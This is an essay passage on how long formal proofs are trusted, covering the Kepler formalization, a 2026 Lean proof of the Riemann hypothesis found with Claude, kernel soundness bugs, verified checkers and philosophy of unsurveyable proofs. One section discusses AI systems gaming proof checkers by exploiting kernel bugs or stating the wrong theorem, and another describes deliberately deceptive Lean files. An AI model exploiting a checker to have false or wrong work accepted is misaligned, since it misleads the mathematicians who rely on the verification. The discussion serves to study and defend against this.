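The team then had to join these pieces. In HOL Light a theorem exists only in the session where the kernel created it, and they had proved the nonlinear inequalities in many parallel sessions. They built a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session if the theorem's digital fingerprint matches one saved in that session. The fingerprint covers the theorem and every definition, type and axiom it depends on.

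Moving the graph result from Isabelle was harder. The team translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, without the proof, and used it as an assumption. The main theorem in HOL Light is that *if* the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete, then the Kepler conjecture is true. Hales and colleagues argue that the Isabelle proof safely justifies the assumption about the graphs. The graphs have at most fifteen nodes, so the claim could in principle be written out as an enormous but finite problem in true-or-false logic, and two consistent systems cannot give different answers to such a problem.

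Mark Adams also applied de Bruijn's idea by recording the kernel's steps for a version of the main theorem and replaying them in HOL Zero, a related proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. That version took all three bodies of computation as assumptions, so the replay rechecked the reasoning in the text but not the computations.

### What was wrong with the original proof

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The list in Hales and colleagues' revision includes misprints, a constant given as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, two constants whose definitions were missing, and a lemma that relied on an unproved bound.

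The most serious error was in the main estimate, the most technical part of the text. Hales had projected the balls around a central one onto a sphere, where lines between them mark out regions, and correctly claimed that it was enough to consider regions bounded by a single polygon. A region can also have a separate group of balls inside it. Hales's argument slid this group, without changing its shape, until it was close enough to the region's boundary to be joined to it. He had overlooked the possibility that a ball in the group would first hit a ball on the other side of one of the lines, which would stop the slide too early. The repair, a new section of about thirteen pages, goes through the ways lines could pass between two such balls and shows that the balls are always too far apart to touch.

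People, not the kernel, noticed this gap while writing the more detailed text that the formalization needed. It was the worst known mistake in the proof and, as with the four colour theorem, it was in the written part, which people could read. Thomas had reported that part as successfully checked, so years of expert refereeing had missed the gap.

The Java program also had a bug in how it handled symmetrical graphs, which Bauer and Nipkow's work uncovered. The original proof never triggered the bug, so the list of graphs was right and no check of that list could have exposed it. In an early draft of the revised proof, the bug made the program miss two graphs. The referees had judged the conjecture correctly, but they had no way to rule out errors like this one.

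### What still had to be trusted

When the project finished, Hales said that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". The official account adds that people still have to oversee the process, but that most of the work no longer needs an expert on packing. An auditor trained in the proof assistants can run the files, look for added axioms and inspect the software. As with Gonthier's proof, someone also has to check the formal statement. Adams advises auditors to assume malicious intent, because a user under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw that nobody would hit by accident, for example in the way the system displays a theorem. Hales reports that by 2022 at least three parties had run every part of the verification: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee.

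Rerunning the files does not test the hand translation from Isabelle to HOL Light, which Hales in 2022 called the weakest link in the project. If the HOL Light version were even slightly stronger than what Bauer and Nipkow had proved, the proof of the Kepler conjecture would depend on an unproved assumption. To run the graph computation in reasonable time, Isabelle also converted the definitions into an ordinary program and accepted its answer, so the converter and the compiler had to be correct as well as the kernel.

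Hales and others have worked to close both gaps. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison made a second, partly automatic translation of the graph definitions, but when Hales wrote his retrospective, someone still had to check it against the first. Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could repeat the graph computation in about 3,000 hours using only kernel steps. Until someone did that, anyone vouching for the theorem could leave most of the half-million lines to the kernels, but had to compare the two sets of graph definitions or trust someone who had.

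## What was checked when the Riemann hypothesis proof was certified in a day?

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and started from a text that other mathematicians had already studied. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no such text. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The release consisted of 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, 17,374,215 lines in all, and a four-page note that does not contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document nobody could read.

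Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. On the day Alpöge released a proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading that draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a warning, because several people using AI models had told him of problems in the draft. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof and declared their "full confidence" that it was correct.

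They based this verdict on four questions that can all be answered without reading the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published the questions eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. They ask whether the formal statement matches what people mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement without extra assumptions, and whether it could be exploiting a bug in the checker.

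### Does the formal statement say what people mean?

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. For a number s greater than 1, it is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

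Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained a one-line formal statement of the hypothesis, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A reader can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes, but has to know Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is why the line has n + 1 and not n. Buzzard gives an example of what happens when someone forgets this. His statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is false because a, b and c can all be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, though any proof of it would fail.

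The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis once had a subtler problem of this kind. Every function in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1, where the usual function has none. Nobody had chosen this value, but Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on it. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the hypothesis would have been trivially false. Fukui recounts that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 in any case. All this happened before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have shaped the statement to suit it.

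A false statement is a fairly safe mistake, since nobody can prove it with a sound checker. A statement that is weaker than people think is more dangerous, because the checker can accept a proof of it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a mild case from the Kepler project. The formal theorem allows a different constant c for each packing, whereas the intended theorem has a single c for all packings, as a reader named Scharf observed in 2017. The conjecture follows from either version, but the kernel could not have detected the difference, which arose even though the project's members were careful.

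In other cases the Lean code proves much less than the paper does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 results with code and found that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were incomplete. Still, a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

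Some statements are also very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a faulty definition had replaced one of the groups on the list with something else, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false. The proof does not rule out a superfluous entry, though, because a longer list only makes it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on it.

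Even in Alpöge's release, people had examined some statements more closely than others. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the release proves four theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the three statements about these functions are the release's own. Two of them consider only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Changing that one symbol to "at least" would have made them false, because some L-functions have zeros with real part 0. The two communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein published an explanation of why all five theorems are stated correctly.

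### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without supporting the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It shows that, with a suitable outside force, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalization of its results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean code does not follow the paper.

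They begin with a simpler example, proving that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A bad proof uses the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the false claim that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They gave this proof to an OpenAI model and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but someone who thought Lean had checked the original proof would have accepted a mistake.

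In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper sums 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a grid, while the Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. Both sums are finite, so the difference does not show that the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Since the formal proof works with the weaker bound, the theorem evidently does not need the stronger one. But the comparison gives no formal support to the paper's lemma, and a mathematician who wants to use that lemma elsewhere has to check it in the ordinary way.

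They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This result covers all possible texts, so a particular lemma may still be easy to translate. In practice, a person can use the Lean proof to vouch for the Navier–Stokes theorem, but not for the paper. Alpöge's release avoided this difficulty because it had no paper, but anyone who now writes a readable version will face it.

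### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can show that a computer program, read as a set of formal rules, meets its specification, but not that a physical computer will behave as those rules describe. He reasoned that a derivation only relates formal objects to one another, so it cannot establish that a formal object matches the thing it stands for.

Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematical questions. Suppose we want a machine to check that a formal statement S means the same as an ordinary question Q. The machine can only compare formal statements, so someone has to write Q formally, as S′. Even if the machine proves that S and S′ are equivalent, we still have to check that S′ means the same as Q, which is the problem we started with. Adding another formal statement S″ repeats the problem, so the process can only end when a person judges that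 some formal statement means what mathematicians mean by Q.

The argument seems right to me only as far as it goes: 

it rules out a formal proof that the two match, but not good evidence that they do. A derivation can also move the human judgement to a statement that is easier to read. Fukui reports that Sutherland linked the Riemann hypothesis, through equivalences that others had formalized separately, to inequalities about whole numbers that do not mention zeros at all. One of them is due to Jeffrey Lagarias. For any whole number n from 1 up, write H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Then the divisors of n add up to at most

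H + eᴴ ln H.

For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the formula gives about 12.83. Someone who is unsure how Lean handles complex functions can read this statement instead. Proving the equivalence also tested Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, since a serious mistake in the definition would probably have made the equivalence impossible to prove.

The work this judgement takes depends on how the statement is written. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, and put the statements in separate files for people to read. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. Though short, the statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to decide whether each one agrees with the usual meaning. The review status is listed in the project's records as "agent-reviewed",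 so an AI had apparently done this reading.

One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups, led to a public dispute that was unresolved four weeks later. A critic claimed that the groups in the construction lack a property that the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, a sound kernel has already confirmed that the groups have it, and any doubt should be about the statement's other 21 local definitions. Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and reported what they mean.

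Alpöge's statement of the Riemann hypothesis needs no definitions of its own, but it relies on a great deal of Mathlib. The five statements and everything they depend on come to 51,692 definitions, theorems and other items. Nobody reread all of these on 20 November. People relied on Mathlib's reviewers and on the many others who had used the same definitions and would probably have found any mistake.

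### Does the code compile?

Much of Lean source code consists of instructions for building proofs, which the kernel cannot check directly. Compiling the code carries out these instructions and sends the results to the kernel. Until someone has compiled a file, nobody knows whether it produces a proof that the kernel accepts.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files without errors, finishing at 16:43 Universal Time on the day of the release. By the next day dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical copies of the exported proof. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, byte for byte, with the official versions, because a doctored library could have changed what the words in the statement meant.

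Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the AI that had helped write the proof also helped check it. The tool might have misreported a result, but both published their logs or scripts, so other people could repeat every step.

Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs and AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes one project of more than 50 million lines in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) and writes that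 people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The current method of exporting proofs to other checkers cannot handle libraries of that size.

A successful compilation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, wrote seven tiny files that Lean builds successfully, six of which are deceptive. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is prime. Three of those six pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the trick, such as one that could give the plus sign a new meaning. Two more rely on an added axiom or a placeholder, which a list of the proof's assumptions reveals. The last skips the kernel during compilation, so someone has to run the finished proof through the kernel again to catch it.

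### Does it prove that statement, without added axioms?

Lean lets users add axioms, and with a bad enough axiom they can prove anything. It also has the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof while a project is unfinished. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, said that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also mentioned a simpler trick, which is to put contradictory assumptions just before the theorem, so that it holds only in a situation that can never arise.

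Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms. Roughly, two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can choose a member from any nonempty collection, and one can treat equivalent things as equal. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and for Alpöge's five theorems it lists only these three.

A clean list of axioms does not show that the theorem is the one people wanted. Hiroki Fukui, the psychiatrist whose history of refereeing describes Alpöge's release, had learned this from his own work. He had submitted a 60-page paper arguing that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake and advised him to formalize the proof in Lean. One step of his argument required that certain polynomials never take square values, but he had shown only that they are not squares of other polynomials. A polynomial that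 is not a square can still take square values. For example, t² + 1 equals 1 at t = 0. In the Lean version he had to state the missing claim as a hypothesis. Lean then verified, using only the standard axioms, that no such magic square exists if the claim is true, which leaves the problem open.

To catch such differences, Lean users can run a program called Comparator. One person writes a challenge file containing the statement they want, with "sorry" in place of a proof. Another supplies a solution file. The user also names the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. According to a copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue, Comparator builds both files in sandboxes and exports the results as plain data. It then confirms that everything the statement depends on is the same in both files, so a solution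 that redefines the plus sign would fail. Finally, it checks the axioms and runs the solution through Lean's kernel.

Community members wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib. Comparator and a separately written program both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Fukui's theorem would have failed this test because it is conditional and Mathlib's statement is not.

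### Could the checkers be wrong?

All this depends on the kernel. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, made with AI assistance. The conjecture, a well-known open problem, is that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 if it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no "sorry" and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

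Within a week, Lean's developers explained what had happened. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression that the disproof put there. Nanoda's author had received a report of this bug and fixed it about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

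Two checkers that each miss one false proof in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their failures are independent and nobody is looking for those failures. Here a single proof combined both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. According to Reservoir's page for Comparator, users who switch nanoda on need only assume that one of the two kernels is correct. That assumption was false in July for anyone with the older version, because both kernels had bugs.

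Checkers can also be only partly independent of each other. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. HOL Light's users build complicated definitions outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a false theorem, but Lean's kernel handles many such definitions directly. Paulson also writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

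Two days later de Moura supplied something close to one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the bugs came from a deliberate search and were not false theorems that people had believed. It does suggest that a second checker is worth running, as long as users keep it current.

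### Checkers that come with proofs

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. A public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, now has 36 of them, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). But a clever enough false proof might pass many checkers, and Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the real remedy was a checker proved never to accept a false theorem.

He first had Claude write a checker that justified each of its steps separately in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Such a program would justify each result it accepted, but not its own method. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision.

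The proof interprets Lean's language in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. A statement also becomes a set, whose members stand for its proofs, so a false statement becomes the empty set. By the theorem about con-leche, everything the program accepts has such an interpretation. If con-leche accepted a proof that 0 = 1, that proof would become a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

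This rules out mistakes in con-leche's design and code, including the kind behind the Collatz disproof, but not faults in the compiler that turns the code into a working program. So Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler fault could let a false proof pass both con-leche and this second version, con-ron, only if two unrelated compilers, or their supporting software, failed in matching ways. Lean began to ship with both checkers in October 2026, about five weeks before Alpöge's release.

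On 20 November the shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because it contained a kind of definition that they did not support. A newer con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Nanoda took nearly 28 minutes. Lean4lean accepted all but five files at first, and accepted those five after Sutherland raised its step limit. By the time of the joint statement, con-ron had also accepted the proof, as had Lean's own kernel and several other checkers. They all worked from the exported data, which contains no programs, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

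On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter version of the proof that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. At a minute a line, a person could read it in just under a working year, compared with 140 years for the original, though many lines would take much longer than a minute. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it in five hours, and all of them accepted it. The new version is a rewriting of the old one, so it is not independent evidence in the way a different proof would be. But an error that depended on a peculiarity of the original files would have had to survive the rewriting.

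### Where the regress stops

Anyone who relies on con-leche still has to trust the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could have let through a false proof. The circularity is limited, because other checkers can examine the same proof, and a false theorem would have to get past both the kernel and con-leche. Fetzer's argument also applies to the theorem about con-leche, which is itself a formal statement. Someone has to read it and judge whether it means what Breitner says it means. The compilers and processors also have to work.

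These rest on the assumption that set theory is consistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) relates Lean's logic to set theory through a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. The result shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory if one adds axioms for certain very large infinite sets. Trusting Lean therefore requires assuming little more than most mathematicians already do, and an inconsistency in set theory would undermine much more than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Better software cannot remove the assumption, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

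### Would an AI exploit a checker?

Developers of ordinary software assume that faults are accidents. An AI system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof has a reason to look for bugs in the checker, and might find one more easily than a proof. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in proof assistants, and the Collatz disproof shows that, with a person involved, they could combine two such bugs.

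In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. He works on Lean and helps maintain its checkers, so he would probably hear of a case. But a successful exploit would look like a proof, so one could have gone unnoticed.

Anyone can recheck a formal proof later, which is an advantage over a referee's judgement. If someone finds a bug in a checker, they can run every stored proof through the corrected version and see which ones fail. Alpöge's proof has already passed checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness, so an exploit would need a fault in what those soundness proofs assume. An AI system could cheat more easily through the definitions. Mathlib had fixed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but many AI-generated projects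 include their own statements, and a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

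## Does anyone know a theorem whose proof no one has surveyed?

Nobody had surveyed the proof of the four colour theorem in 1976 or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, yet people soon told others that both theorems were true. On J. L. Austin's account, telling others that a theorem is true amounts to claiming to know it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that people could know such a theorem, but only in the way they know the results of experiments. That same year, three computer scientists argued that long mechanical proofs would never convince anybody.

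### Tymoczko's argument

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and a posteriori, or empirical, if it does. Anyone can work out from an armchair that two even numbers add up to an even number, but has to look outside to find out whether it is raining. Mathematics is the traditional example of a priori knowledge, and Tymoczko thought the four colour theorem was an exception. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument roughly like this:

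1. Mathematical proofs convince people, people can survey them, and people could in principle write them out formally.
2. The four colour proof convinces people, who could in principle formalize it, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime.
3. People accept the unsurveyed part because they trust the computer, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical.
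4. Accepting the proof therefore brings experiments into mathematics, and the four colour theorem is the first theorem that people know a posteriori.

Duede and Davey (2024) explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the third step relies on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true answers. That claim is about physical machines, like a claim about the accuracy of a telescope, and nobody can establish it by pure thought. Tymoczko concluded that philosophers should stop believing that mathematics has no empirical content, that it never uses experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in science. But he did not doubt the theorem, and he agreed that people knew it.

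The demand that proofs be surveyable goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to Enayat, Wittgenstein meant that people must be able to reproduce a proof and recognise that they have reproduced the same one, not that it has to be short or easy. Suppose two people each try to prove that 400 + 300 = 700 by drawing 400 strokes, then 300 more, and counting them all. They may get different totals, and neither can tell by looking whether they drew the same thing. If they write the sum in ordinary numerals, they can compare their work at a glance.

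Wittgenstein also used this idea to distinguish proofs from experiments. Repeating an experiment means setting up the same conditions and finding out what happens, whereas repeating a proof means reproducing every step and the result. If you reach a different result, you have not repeated the proof. Running a program looks more like an experiment, since the user starts it and waits for the output.

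Kenneth Appel gave a partial answer in 1984, in a passage quoted by Secco and Pereira, when he described what he called an easily replicable proof. Its readers get a copy of the program, a way to check the inputs and evidence that the program ran to the end, and doubters can write their own program. Nobody surveys the calculation, but people can reproduce it and recognise that they have done so. His own proof with Wolfgang Haken did not do well by this standard, but the 1997 proof did, because its programs and data were online.

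### Was the computer anything new?

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that I cannot follow, my limitations do not make it a different kind of proof. Likewise, a computer that uses ordinary methods of proof produces an ordinary proof, even if no mathematician can follow it. Worries about mistakes concern whether the proof is correct.

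This is a good answer to Tymoczko's first premise, but it does not show that anyone knows the theorem, because a correct proof left unchecked on a disk gives nobody any knowledge. The logician Dag Prawitz accepted that people who rely on a computer for part of a deduction know the theorem only a posteriori. But he denied that this makes their knowledge shaky, since a computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

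Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that the computer had changed anything. They argued that calculation has always had an empirical side, whoever does it. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper relies on having read and copied every digit correctly, which nobody can establish by pure thought. If such reliance makes knowledge empirical, people knew theorems a posteriori long before 1976.

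Appel told a story that supports them. In 1977 Haken's son, then a graduate student, gave a talk about the proof at Berkeley. Listeners over forty distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger listeners had the better instinct, since nearly all the errors people later found were in the hand-checked part.

E. R. Swart also thought the difference was one of degree. A proof by exhaustion reduces a theorem to a list of cases, shows that the list is complete, and checks every case. If the list is short and the cases are simple, a person can check them mentally. If it is long or complicated, the person needs paper, and eventually a computer. Swart's three stages are the same whichever method is used, and there is no obvious number of cases at which a deduction becomes an experiment.

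If Detlefsen, Luker and Swart are right, our knowledge of the four colour theorem has an empirical element, but so does our knowledge of any theorem with a long proof. The philosopher Tyler Burge did not accept even this claim.

### Memory and testimony

In the middle of a proof, a mathematician may use a lemma that she remembers proving that morning. Burge argued in 1998 that she is not using her memory as a scientific instrument. She does not have to test it first, and she does not cite it as evidence. If she did cite it, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories. Duede and Davey, defending Burge, say that she infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. Her grounds are therefore still a priori, although she has to give them up if she discovers that she misremembered.

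Burge called memory a resource for reason, and contrasted it with a thermometer, which supplies facts that reasoning alone could not. He thought other people's words could be a resource for reason too. In his view, someone who understands what another person tells them may accept it unless there is a reason for doubt, and this entitlement can be a priori.

He treated Appel and Haken's computer likewise. It did their reasoning, faster and without tiring, and in principle they could say at any moment what it was doing. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. (They describe the program as checking that 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. It actually tested whether configurations were reducible, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Appel and Haken were therefore entitled to believe the output unless they had reason to think the machine was faulty. Engineers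 still had to test the computer, but on this view the tests showed that it could do the reasoning, and were not a premise in the proof.

The comparison with memory seems too generous to computers. Nobody can check memory in general without using memory, so people have little choice but to trust it by default. They can test a computer by other means, and would think badly of a mathematician who relied on an untested one.

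Tymoczko and Burge agreed that people know the four colour theorem but disagreed about what kind of knowledge it is, so their disagreement matters little to someone deciding whether to vouch for the theorem. Burge's condition is also close to Austin's, since both allow a person to claim knowledge without ruling out every possible mistake, as long as there is no concrete reason to suspect one.

### Does this extend to AI?

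Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has nearly always been right, other people have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim. But unlike Appel and Haken, they cannot say what reasoning is being done for them.

Duede and Davey think that a trained neural network is like this genius. Suppose researchers train a network to determine whether a graph can be coloured with four colours, and it never makes a mistake on new examples. They then give it a long list of graphs, and a minute later it classifies them all as colourable. The researchers understand how they trained the network and can read every number inside it, but they don't know what procedure it follows. They have strong reasons to believe the answer, but Duede and Davey think they lack mathematical knowledge of it.

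The researchers can still get knowledge from the network if it produces something they can check. In 2023 a team used a language model to write programs that search for cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of points, each given by eight coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of three in every coordinate. The largest known had 496 points, and the team found one with 512. To check it, you take each of the 130,816 pairs of points, work out the one third point that would break the rule, and confirm that it is not in the set. The set is a certificate because this check does not depend on how the model came up with the program.

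When an opaque machine outputs a proof too long to read, Duede and Davey recommend a transparent proof checker. Someone who understands the checker can say, in principle, that it is on inference 15,435 and confirming that a particular rule applies. The checker does for the reader what Appel and Haken's program did for them. People can therefore gain a priori knowledge of a theorem even though a machine they don't understand found the proof and nobody can survey it. The Riemann hypothesis is a close example, since Claude produced the proof and kernels checked it.

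But a checker is transparent only to people who understand it. Few mathematicians have studied Lean's kernel, and even its developers missed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Most people who now rely on the Riemann hypothesis trust the word of those who understand the checkers and those who ran them. They can know that the hypothesis is true, but only by testimony, which is how most mathematicians know most theorems outside their field.

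### Belief as a social process

Tymoczko assumed that the four colour proof was convincing. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that any proof becomes convincing through what other mathematicians do with it. Someone with a new proof runs down the hall to explain it to a colleague. If the colleague is interested, the author writes it up and circulates a draft, then referees read it. Readers put the argument into their own words, generalise it, use the theorem in other proofs and find connections with other subjects. Any of these stages can expose mistakes, and a theorem that survives them all earns people's confidence. Most theorems never get that far because they are ignored. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that his colleagues published 200,000 a year.

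One of their examples fits the theory less well than they suggest, because expert readers could not settle a dispute and an independent calculation then favored one side. An American group and a Japanese group calculated the same object in topology and got contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both badly wanted to. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

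De Millo and his colleagues were mainly attacking program verification, the attempt to prove that software meets its specification. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. Nobody would read such a proof, explain it to a friend or borrow an idea from it, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all. They did not expect this to happen, because they thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question and that for a real program of any size, "the message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" In a reply titled *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited them with excellent observations but thought they had reached the wrong conclusions about verification.

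Events have supported Lamport on that point. When the Riemann proof appeared, people used con-leche, Breitner's verified checker, and the fact that it was verified affected their confidence. Nobody had read the proof itself, yet it convinced experts within a day because they had good reasons to trust the checkers. De Millo and colleagues had overlooked the possibility of studying the checker instead of the proof.

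Richard Lipton, one of the three, did not need to read a proof to believe it either. In a 2009 blog post, *the four color theorem*, he wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof was correct, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had told him about helping with the programming. He also liked that Haken often said he and Appel had done only the last 20 per cent of the work, and thought that "someone like that deserves to be right."

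De Millo and colleagues were right that confidence depends on a community, though the community now spends much of its effort on things other than the proof, such as reading and reusing the definitions in Mathlib, writing rival checkers and rerunning one another's results. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe how formalizers test a definition by trying it on many examples. A leader of one such project told them that these tests are not foolproof and that some mistakes appear only when someone tries something "very bizarre or very deep." De Millo and colleagues described a very similar process for theorems. They also pointed out, nine years before Fetzer's paper, that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must itself be informal.

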